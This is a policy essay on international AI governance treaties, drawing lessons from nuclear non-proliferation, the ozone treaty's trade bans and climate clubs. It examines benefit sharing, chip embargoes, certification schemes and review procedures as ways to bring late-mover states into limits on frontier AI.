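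In the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It probably deserves some of the credit for how few countries have these weapons, but many states also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Stafford and Trager think help with civilian nuclear technology was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine did without nuclear weapons.

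### States that stayed out or left

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most of the main exporters then began requiring customers to accept non-proliferation agreements. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that, after this change, the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the treaty. Access to technology may therefore have encouraged more restraint once states outside the treaty could no longer get it so easily.

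In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates exporters' rules, made an exception for India. It let members sell India reactors and fuel although India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was keeping its weapons. In return, India agreed to open its civilian nuclear plants to inspection. The inspections were a gain, but other countries had given up nuclear weapons for similar access. A large late mover in AI might conclude that it could hold out and get an exemption later.

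North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice, and no one can take back what its scientists have learned. In a separate deal in 1994, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and supplies of fuel oil if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed before either reactor was finished. Each government could claim that the other had not kept its promises.

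Many states that stayed in the treaty believe they have received too little. Article IV sets no amounts or deadlines, and the IAEA's technical aid depends largely on voluntary contributions. Developing countries have complained at the treaty's review conferences that export controls deny them technology they are entitled to. An AI treaty could avoid some of these complaints by stating how much computing power each joining state would get, and when.

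### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Reactors and trained physicists can also help a weapons programme. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also found that states in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

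Neither finding establishes how much the help or the treaty changed, because a government already considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors, and one with no interest in a bomb gives up little by signing. But the findings can both be true, since civilian help may make a state more able to build weapons while the treaty makes it less inclined to.

AI is probably harder to share safely than nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons normally need about 90 percent, so inspectors can measure the difference. No similar threshold separates civilian AI models from dangerous ones. A model that helps a hospital write software may also help a criminal break into the hospital's network.

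### What leaders could share

In an AI version of this bargain, leading states or companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money made from AI, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| What a late mover gets | Possible forms | Could the giver withdraw it? |
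|---|---|---|
| Models | Cheap subscriptions or APIs | Yes |
| | Downloadable weights | No |
| Computing power | Cloud credits, time in a shared data centre | Yes |
| | Chips delivered to the country | Not easily |
| Skills | Training programmes, research grants, published methods | Only future help |
| Revenue | Cash transfers, a share of profits, a global fund | Only future payments |

The report finds three motives for sharing. Some supporters want to speed up growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. Leading states may also want something in return, such as diplomatic support, larger markets or cooperation on safety. These aims can conflict, because a leader seeking restraint in return would prefer to share things it could withdraw if the other state broke its word, while a country seeking independence wants things nobody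 can take away.

The benefits also depend on basic infrastructure. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent were online in 2023. Chips are also of limited use without skilled people, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there.

Cost is another barrier. In January 2025 a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT would have taken at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. But the price of using AI of a given capability has been falling quickly, and good open-weight models are free to download. This helps users but makes access less useful as a bargaining tool, because a government has no reason to accept limits in return for something it can already get. The American offer of technology without conditions has the same effect.

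Stafford and Trager suggest that controls on the spread of technology help preserve the value of sharing it. But Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could abuse such controls by restricting trade that would have happened anyway, then lifting the restrictions in return for concessions. The difference between a bargain and coercion would depend partly on whether the restricted technology was really dangerous.

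Governments have so far agreed only small programmes. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI access and training in developing countries. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI projects in Africa. The US export credit agency approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. None of these aid and export programmes required the countries that benefited to limit AI training. Governments were discussing larger ideas, such as a global fund for AI skills and regional pools of chips, but these were still proposals in late 2026. So no state has yet accepted a limit on frontier AI in return for access.

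### Supervised computing power for members

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes access to technology depend on membership. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would have to follow the ban too.

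The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Only parties could own or operate these facilities, and they could normally buy AI chips from one another. Parties could also keep using existing AI models.

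In a post about states that stay outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and bear some of their costs.

This could be a good offer for a country that mainly wants to use AI, but India would probably find it less attractive. At the start, India would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors to train even a fairly small national model, such as the one with 7 billion parameters in the earlier example. The United States and China would also be the first members of the governing council, each with a veto, though the draft allows the council to grow. A guaranteed amount of computing time and a right of appeal might make the offer more acceptable.

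Large data centres could stay where they are, in private ownership. A country that kept chips on its territory would keep some ability to resume training if the promised access never came, much as the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model keeps its threat to race. That ability is also dangerous, because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a state that kept its chips might be able to build superintelligence before others could intervene, whereas a state that had to rebuild the whole industry could need a decade or more.

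### Would sharing spread the danger?

Shared chips, models or methods could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop a biological weapon. They could also bring more developers to the frontier, where competition may tempt them to skimp on safety tests. Dennis and colleagues think these harms could in some cases outweigh the benefits of sharing.

Sharing too much technology could even start the race it was meant to prevent. In the numerical example, a leader that shared one discovery too many would cut its lead from two to one, and the laggard would then prefer to race. The leader has to share enough to keep the laggard interested in the pact without letting it catch up. Many late movers want to catch up, so they might well see such a pact as a way to keep them behind.

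Leaders could reduce the risk by sharing narrow applications, such as tools for diagnosing disease or improving harvests. They could also offer general models only through an API, where the developer can refuse dangerous requests. Cloud companies could check whether customers use shared computing power for forbidden training. Leaders could also share purely protective technology, even with rivals. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions to prevent collisions.

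These safeguards suit a country that wants better clinics but do little for one that wants independence, because they leave a foreign government or company in control. The objection to sharing technology is strongest for model weights and training methods, which nobody can recall after release. A treaty could therefore offer supervised services widely and release weights only when tests found little risk of serious misuse. States such as France and India probably wouldn't give up their own frontier plans in exchange for that.

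### Who would enforce the promise afterwards?

A late mover might give up its own research in return for a promised share of the leader's gains from transformative AI. The leader makes that promise while the late mover can still threaten to race. By the time the leader has to share the gains, it may be so powerful that the threat no longer matters. Stafford and Trager's model doesn't solve this problem, because it ends when the leader reaches transformative AI, and the late mover gets no share of that discovery.

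Ukraine's experience is a warning. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for power-station fuel from Russia and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. The fuel came while Ukraine was still handing over the warheads. The assurances were supposed to last after the warheads had gone, but Russia broke them in 2014 by seizing Crimea.

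Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI began with a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the rest to a non-profit organisation. The cap made it harder to attract investors, and OpenAI removed it in 2025. A legally binding commitment would be harder to drop, but the courts enforcing it would be in the leading country, whose government could change the law.

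Some late movers would keep bargaining power because they host companies that the leader depends on, but most countries have no such companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the leading AI processors. As long as the leader needed these supplies, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could threaten to withhold them, though a sufficiently advanced AI might help the leader to replace them.

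Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might still share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them and keep the peace. It might, but sharing would be the leader's choice. If the leader later stopped sharing, a country that had come to depend on foreign AI would be worse off than if it had never relied on the leader's promise.

A late mover is safest if it gets the benefits early, as chips on its own territory, trained people or shares in the companies. Shares carry the least risk of misuse, but the leader's government could freeze them. Chips and skills are harder to take away, but a state would also need them to build its own dangerous systems. A halt that also binds the leader would avoid the problem while it lasted, because nobody would gain a decisive advantage.

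### Building models together

Middle-sized states could pool their money, chips and researchers and depend less on anyone's promise. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends such "compute coalitions" for countries that must now choose between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Its examples are the European Union's AI Continent Action Plan and a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African initiative is developing models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies.

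These projects are mostly meant to serve local uses and increase independence. Reaching the frontier would cost far more. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power for one leading training run could cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. Ten countries could split that cost at $100 million each, which most middle-sized economies could afford. But they would have to pay again for new training runs as the frontier advanced, and buy chips from a supply chain that the United States can restrict.

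Countries that pool resources to build an AI model face their own free-rider problem. If the members publish the model's weights, every other country benefits without paying. They could limit access to members, but then the model would do less for poorer countries that could not afford to join. The members would also have to agree on where to put the data centre and who would control the finished model. The physics laboratory CERN, on which such proposals are often based, shares research that has little immediate military value.

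Pooling might improve the members' bargaining position. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped AI development, the next closest developer could catch up in a couple of years. A serious joint project would give the two leaders a stronger reason to offer access in return for restraint. Countries that were close to a nuclear bomb in the 1960s had similar leverage and could demand civilian nuclear technology. But if the negotiations failed, the project would add another developer to the race.

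The members could reduce that risk by agreeing from the start to stay below a treaty's compute threshold. They could then build models for their own languages and public services without approaching the frontier. How much this would offer them depends on the threshold. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would leave room for most national projects, but the MIRI draft's limit is a hundred times lower.

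## Can trade measures bring outsiders in?

Besides offering benefits to states that join, the parties to an agreement can make it costly to stay out by restricting trade with non-parties. The Montreal Protocol included such measures, and every UN member eventually joined it.

Trade measures work best when most of an outsider's trading partners take part, and when the outsider would lose more in trade than it gains by free-riding. An AI agreement could probably meet both conditions for most countries, because advanced chips come from very few suppliers. The United States and China are much harder cases, since each can retaliate and may expect to gain more from frontier AI than from trade.

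### How a tipping point works

In the earlier example of ten states, each state that exercised restraint lost 3 units and gave every state, including itself, 1 unit, so it could gain 2 by dropping its restraint. Now suppose that open trade between two states is worth half a unit to each, and that parties and non-parties stop trading with each other, while non-parties still trade among themselves.

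| Other states in the treaty | Trade gains if it joins | Trade gains if it stays out | Extra trade gains from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | Stay out |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Stay out |
| 7 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Join |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | Join |

Once seven other states have joined, the extra trade from joining is worth more than the 2 units a state would gain by free-riding, so it does better to join. Each new party increases the incentive to join, because it gives the parties one more trading partner and leaves outsiders with one fewer.

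Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) derive the general condition in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. With N identical states, a gain g from free-riding and a value t for open trade with one partner, a state prefers to join when the number of other parties is above (N − 1)/2 + g/(2t). For the ten states, this threshold is 6.5. The threshold is always more than half of the other states, so a government that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join will stay out too. The ten states could all end up inside the treaty, with 11.5 units each, or all outside, with 4.5 each.

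A minimum-participation rule can get states past this point. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when seven states have ratified it. Ratifying early is then safe, because the treaty binds no one until the seventh ratification. Once it takes effect, each of the other three states does better by joining.

There is no tipping point if trade is worth too little. If open trade were worth only 0.2 units per partner, trade with all nine others would be worth 1.8, and a state would rather free-ride even if it were the last one outside. The same would happen if trade kept its original value but free-riding were worth more than 4.5 units, as it might be for a state that expected to win a race to advanced AI.

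### The ozone treaty's trade bans

The 1987 version of the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* required parties to the ozone treaty to ban imports of controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. Developed countries could, but had to count those exports as their own consumption. The parties later replaced this rule with an export ban that applied to all of them.

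UNEP's *Article 4* in its current form covers more than the chemicals themselves, and provides for a ban on imports of products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Parties must also discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them.

A non-party is exempt from the bans on chemicals and products if a meeting of the parties finds that it follows the treaty's limits and has supplied data to show it. The bans therefore penalise a state's conduct rather than its refusal to sign. A state that has joined the treaty but not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

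The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible.

Under its minimum-participation rule, the treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. So by the time the bans applied, an outsider was cut off from most of the world market. The bans were meant to persuade states to join and to stop CFC production from moving to those that didn't. The negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more.

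The bans put pressure on India and also seem to have brought in South Korea. South Korea first expanded its CFC production, then joined in 1992, when its exporters risked losing foreign markets. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the limits anyway, partly to protect its exports.

*Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) used the dates on which countries ratified the treaty to estimate whether one government's decision sped up or delayed the others'. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, it found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restrictions. However, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund just months after the import ban began, so the effect of the threat is hard to separate from that of the money.

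*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares treaties that can deny benefits to a single defector with treaties that cannot. It uses a weighted average of non-participants' emissions to estimate what participants would have emitted without each treaty. Kyoto and Paris had no measurable effect, but the ozone treaty's Kigali Amendment sharply reduced participants' HFC emissions. The paper attributes this difference to the ozone treaty's ability to deny benefits to individual states. This explanation is doubtful, because the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not start until 2033. Some governments may already be preparing for the ban, but the treaty's fund for developing countries and the supply of substitutes could explain the result just as well.

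### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for climate change. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution making the goods caused. *Climate Clubs* tests this in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne and tariffs of up to 10 percent.

Without a tariff, the club collapses. With a carbon price of $12.50 or $25, a tariff of about 2 percent brings in nearly every region. A price of $50 requires a tariff of around 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff achieves little, because such deep emissions cuts would cost most regions far more than the lost trade would.

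Moderate trade penalties can thus support moderate obligations. A duty to test AI models before release is probably moderate, and a tariff might well persuade a government to accept it. A duty to give up frontier AI altogether is closer to the $100 carbon price, or even more demanding.

Nordhaus also assumes that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep this promise, since governments generally refrain from imposing tariffs only because they expect others to refrain too. In their model, retaliation makes membership less attractive and raises the tipping point, or in some cases removes it altogether, so that nobody joins.

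### Testing the trade link on students

Barrett and Dannenberg ran an experiment with 600 students at two German universities to see whether people would reach the tipping point. The students played in groups of five for 25 rounds and earned €0.04 per token. In each round they handed in a red card to cooperate or a black card to refuse. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods.

For the first five rounds, trade did not depend on cooperation, and a student always earned three tokens more by refusing to cooperate. Before each later set of five rounds, the group voted on whether to make trade depend on cooperation. The table shows what a student earned per round when it did, both when trade was worth a lot and when it was worth less.

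| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable trade: cooperate | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Valuable trade: refuse | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Less valuable trade: cooperate | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Less valuable trade: refuse | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

When trade is valuable, a student does better by cooperating once three others do, but when it is less valuable, all four others have to cooperate first. A failed attempt can leave everyone worse off. If two students cooperate and three refuse when trade is valuable, the two earn 7 tokens each and the three earn 15 each, whereas all five would have earned 17 if nobody had cooperated.

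In some groups, a single vote was enough to impose the link, and everyone could then choose whether to cooperate. In others, the link needed three votes when trade was more valuable and four when it was less valuable, and those who voted for it had to cooperate for the next five rounds. Each combination had 20 groups.

| | One vote was enough | Majority needed, with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable trade | 19 groups tried the link and 15 succeeded | 19 tried it and almost all succeeded |
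| Less valuable trade | All 20 tried it and fewer than half succeeded | Three-quarters tried it and succeeded |

Support for the link grew over time where it needed a majority, and wavered where one vote was enough. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that success required a majority and a commitment by that majority. A few governments that cut off trade before others had agreed to follow could therefore leave everyone worse off. However, the students in the study were equals, and none could threaten another player individually, as a large country can.

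### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union has gone furthest in linking climate policy to trade. Its carbon border charge covers imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay roughly what an EU producer would have paid for the same emissions, minus any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid at home. A foreign government can therefore keep the revenue by pricing carbon itself.

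The EU has required importers to report emissions since October 2023, and its carbon border charge applies to goods imported from January 2026. Importers cannot buy the certificates needed to pay it until February 2027, and the full rate will not apply until 2034. The evidence so far is therefore about how governments react to the prospect of a charge.

Some countries have moved toward the carbon pricing that the EU wanted its carbon border charge to encourage. Türkiye, which exports a lot of steel to Europe, passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for its own emissions market. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Both had already been planning these steps, so the charge may have sped them up without being the main reason. India objects that the charge is unfair to developing countries, and Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization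 (WTO). In August 2025, as part of a trade deal with the United States, the European Commission promised to look for more flexibility in applying it.

Exporters can also avoid much of the charge by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. An AI company could similarly offer a fully tested model in countries that require tests while continuing forbidden training for customers at home. An import rule that applied only to the product would not cover that training.

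### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, avoid that problem by judging the country a product comes from. They propose an International AI Organization that would check whether a country's laws met a common minimum standard and whether its regulators enforced them. For example, the standard could require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

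Under a certification scheme, certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries. Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short of international standards.

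The design is meant to make enforcement automatic. Normally each government would prefer that others bear the cost of punishing an outsider, which is itself a free-rider problem. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export rules a condition of certification, so that any country that kept trading freely with outsiders would lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that this could backfire if a key market left, because others might follow. In late 2026, the regime would have to start without the United States, so its members would have to choose between American AI and their certificates from the first day.

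Banning goods because of the AI in their supply chains would also be very hard. The ozone parties gave up on a similar idea for goods made with CFCs, and AI leaves even less trace. A customs officer who can test a refrigerator for CFCs has no way to tell whether an engineer designed it with an unlicensed model. Restricting AI services themselves would be more practical, since customers pay for them and companies have to advertise them.

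Two features could make certification attractive to late movers. National regulators would inspect their own companies, which would reduce the risk of leaking secrets to rivals. Countries without the staff to monitor companies could ask the organisation to do it. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could escape the rules by moving a frontier project into its armed forces.

### How the MIRI draft treats outsiders

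The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to anyone outside the agreement. They would need authorisation to sell outsiders other advanced chips. Sales of chipmaking machines between parties would also need the consent of the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

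Outsiders could still rent chips in a party's data centres, where inspectors would check for forbidden training. The draft's commentary suggests parties could end this access, and access to AI models, if they needed to apply more pressure. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties, partly so that foreign companies that skimp on safety cannot undercut those that follow the rules.

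The draft would also bar parties and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. These limits are proposed because relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a few who left could make a large difference to an outsider's programme. They go much further than the ozone treaty, which committed governments to discouraging exports of technology but did not stop chemists from teaching.

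Unlike the ozone treaty, the draft does not exempt non-parties that follow its limits, so even a compliant non-party could not run an AI chip factory. This would be awkward for Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips but which China does not accept as a state that can join treaties. Exempting non-parties that comply would help Taiwan, and might also suit a government willing to accept the limits but not a council led by the United States and China.

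### A coalition without the superpowers

The MIRI draft relies on the United States and China to lead. A separate proposal describes what middle powers could do without those two countries. Middle powers have some influence but cannot realistically compete in the AI race themselves. Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, members would not have to confront a superpower.

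Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on AI research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Both this proposal and the MIRI draft allow force as a last resort, but attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war as catastrophic as the outcome the attack was meant to prevent.

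The population requirement would give late movers a strong bargaining position. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have roughly 30 percent of the world's GDP but about 9 percent of its people. To meet the requirement, they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan. The EU and India alone could just about meet both requirements. India would presumably ask for a lot in return, as it did before it joined the ozone treaty.

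Twenty percent is probably too low to be a tipping point. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model with retaliation, a state joins only when more than half of the others have. Real countries differ in size, and a coalition that included the main chip suppliers would have more power than another coalition with the same GDP. Even so, a country that trades mainly with the United States or China would lose more by joining than by staying out. The members would have to accept those losses for years while waiting for others to join.

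The proposal's supporters recognise that even complete isolation might not stop a superpower once it believes that it is close to a decisive advantage. In the earlier model of a race, a trade penalty would have to match the concession that the leader needed. That would be $400 billion if the leader's government valued cooperation at $5 trillion, and more than $1 trillion if it considered the risk a hoax.

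### The chip supply chain

Much of the leverage in all these designs comes from restricting access to chips. Like an ordinary trade penalty, cutting off a country's chips makes it costly to stay outside the agreement, but it also makes the forbidden activity harder.

Producing an advanced AI chip involves a few companies in a few countries, as Scher and colleagues described the industry in 2025:

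| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia | United States |
| Manufacturing the processor | TSMC, with about 90 percent of the most advanced production | Taiwan |
| Building the machines that print the smallest circuits | ASML, the only supplier | Netherlands |
| Making the high-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

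A new entrant would have to reproduce every step. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a country that could not replace them would see its stock shrink. A chip embargo by these suppliers would therefore almost completely block most late movers from frontier training.

China is the main exception. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces them without ASML's most advanced machines. These chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best, and China has struggled to make enough of them. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of such a machine by 2025, but it had not yet produced working chips. American export controls therefore still hurt Chinese developers, but would hurt them less in five years if China's factories caught up.

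American policy has also been inconsistent. The US government stopped Nvidia's sales of one reduced-performance chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and agreed in December to the sale of a more powerful one. In November 2026 it promised new restrictions. Companies and foreign governments may reasonably expect the next restriction to be negotiable.

Remote access weakens an embargo further. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which lets them use the hardware without importing it. The MIRI draft would deal with this by monitoring how customers use the chips. That could work in member states, but a non-party with a large data centre could rent it to anyone.

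Smuggling matters more when the compute threshold is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, 1,600 chips, which would have cost around $50 million in 2025, would reach it in about a week. A national embargo might not stop that many chips from getting through, but it would make a training run a hundred times larger much harder.

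More efficient training is probably the most serious long-term weakness. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an outsider with a thirtieth of the computing power needed for a dangerous system would have enough in a little over three years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved up to about two years of ordinary progress. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Without limits on research, a chip embargo would mostly delay outsiders, as the efficiency of Kimi K3 already suggests.

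### Retaliation against single members

A superpower can retaliate against a few members of a coalition rather than all of it. In 2012 the European Union began requiring airlines to hold emission permits for all flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to comply and held up orders for Airbus aircraft, a move that mattered most to the few countries that build them. The US Congress authorized its government to bar American airlines from taking part. That November, the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents.

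In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and the Canadian government dropped the tax two days later. A middle power that restricted American AI services could expect similar treatment. China has comparable means of pressure, including control of most of the world's processing of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need.

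The middle-power proposal would have all members impose each penalty at the same time, so that no government had to act first. This would help, but the superpower could still choose which member to retaliate against. The Netherlands would be an obvious target because ASML matters so much and relies on American components. Members might have to promise to compensate any member that was targeted, which would add to the cost of joining.

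The MIRI draft would avoid most of this pressure because both superpowers would be members, and few other countries would then be able to stay out. But the superpowers are the two hardest states to persuade, they would have to be persuaded first, and trade measures do little to help with that. The middle-power coalition looks easier to start but would have much less power.

### Would trade law allow it?

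WTO rules generally forbid governments from discriminating between similar products from different countries. Trager and colleagues think import and export controls on AI could still be legal. The rules allow exceptions for measures that protect life and health, as long as the measures are neither arbitrary nor a disguised way to protect local companies.

A government that relied on such an exception might have to show that its measure was necessary. WTO panels consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely the measure restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important, but it would be harder to show that banning a foreign chatbot contributed much to preventing one. An agreed international standard would strengthen the case, as would exempting outsiders that met the standard without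 joining.

There is also an exception for essential security interests. Governments have used it broadly, but beyond matters such as nuclear material and arms, it applies mainly in war or another emergency in international relations. A permanent ban on ordinary AI services might not qualify.

Trade law may not be the main obstacle in practice. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can block the ruling by appealing. This makes it easier for a coalition to impose trade measures and for its targets to retaliate.

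### What coercion looks like to a late mover

A treaty that denied chips to outsiders would look much like the gatekeeping Pakistan's foreign minister warned about. India, China and other countries have already faced export controls that served American interests, so they would not easily believe that new ones were only about safety.

The ozone treaty faced a milder version of this suspicion. But under its trade bans, countries risked losing only a chemical they could replace, and the treaty offered to help them switch. An AI embargo would itself keep a late mover behind, and the treaty might also require it to stay behind.

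Governments could make the threat easier to accept by announcing the date and conditions well in advance and exempting every country that met them. They could also start the benefits before the penalties. A late mover that already had guaranteed computing time would have something to lose by leaving, and less reason to think the parties wanted to exclude it. The restrictions would also have to apply to rich outsiders. If the parties cut off Nigeria's chip supply because it refused to sign, but kept buying AI from a company in the United States, which had also refused, late movers would be right to call it gatekeeping.

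## Can review cycles tighten an agreement over time?

Late movers are likely to accept only weak terms at the start, so supporters of a treaty often hope to strengthen it later through regular reviews. This worked under the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can tighten a limit for everyone. Reviews have achieved less under the Paris Agreement, where each country sets its own target and the others can only comment on it.

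Training methods improve every year, so developers can build more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. An AI treaty would therefore need frequent revisions just to stay as strict as it was at the start.

### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

Three panels of experts report to the Montreal Protocol's parties at least every four years. One covers the state of the ozone layer, the second covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third covers the technology and cost of substitutes. Engineers from the affected industries sit on the technology panel, so it can tell governments which uses of a chemical already have a replacement.

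The parties can then tighten the limits through a procedure called adjustment:

1. A party proposes a lower limit or an earlier date for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet.
2. The parties try to reach a consensus. If they fail, they can vote. The change needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
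3. Six months after the official notice of the decision, the change binds every party, including any that opposed it. No parliament has to ratify it.

If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, a change needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones, so neither group can impose a change on the other. The original 1987 rule required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the parties' consumption, which favoured the largest users. The parties replaced that rule in 1990, when they were trying to bring in China and India.

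The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped, because a government that knows it could lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

Adding a new chemical is harder. It requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. That is why 23 of the 198 parties still had no obligation to limit HFCs in late 2026, ten years after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment. The main changes for two groups of chemicals show how the procedures work together:

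| Year | What the parties agreed | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Developed countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1998 | Original treaty |
| 1990 | They would stop by 2000 | Adjustment |
| 1992 | They would stop by 1996 | Adjustment |
| 1992 | Developed countries would phase out HCFCs by 2030 | Amendment |
| 2007 | They would do so by 2020, and developing countries by 2030 instead of 2040 | Adjustment |

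The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 limits would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the upper atmosphere. Most of the treaty's effect therefore came from decisions its parties made later, and a government that joined in 1988 accepted much stricter duties than the text then contained.

### How the Paris Agreement reviews targets

Under the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep global warming well below 2°C, each party submits a target for its own emissions every five years. Each target should go further than the last, but no institution can reject one that doesn't. Parties are legally required to submit a target, but not to meet it.

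Governments then report on their progress, normally every two years. Technical experts check the reports and point out possible improvements, and other governments can ask questions. Every five years the parties also take stock of their combined progress, without grading individual countries. They first did this in 2023 and were supposed to use the results in their next targets.

Those targets were due in February 2025. By September, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). More than a hundred had done so by the end of the UN climate conference that November, and the late countries faced no penalty for the delay.

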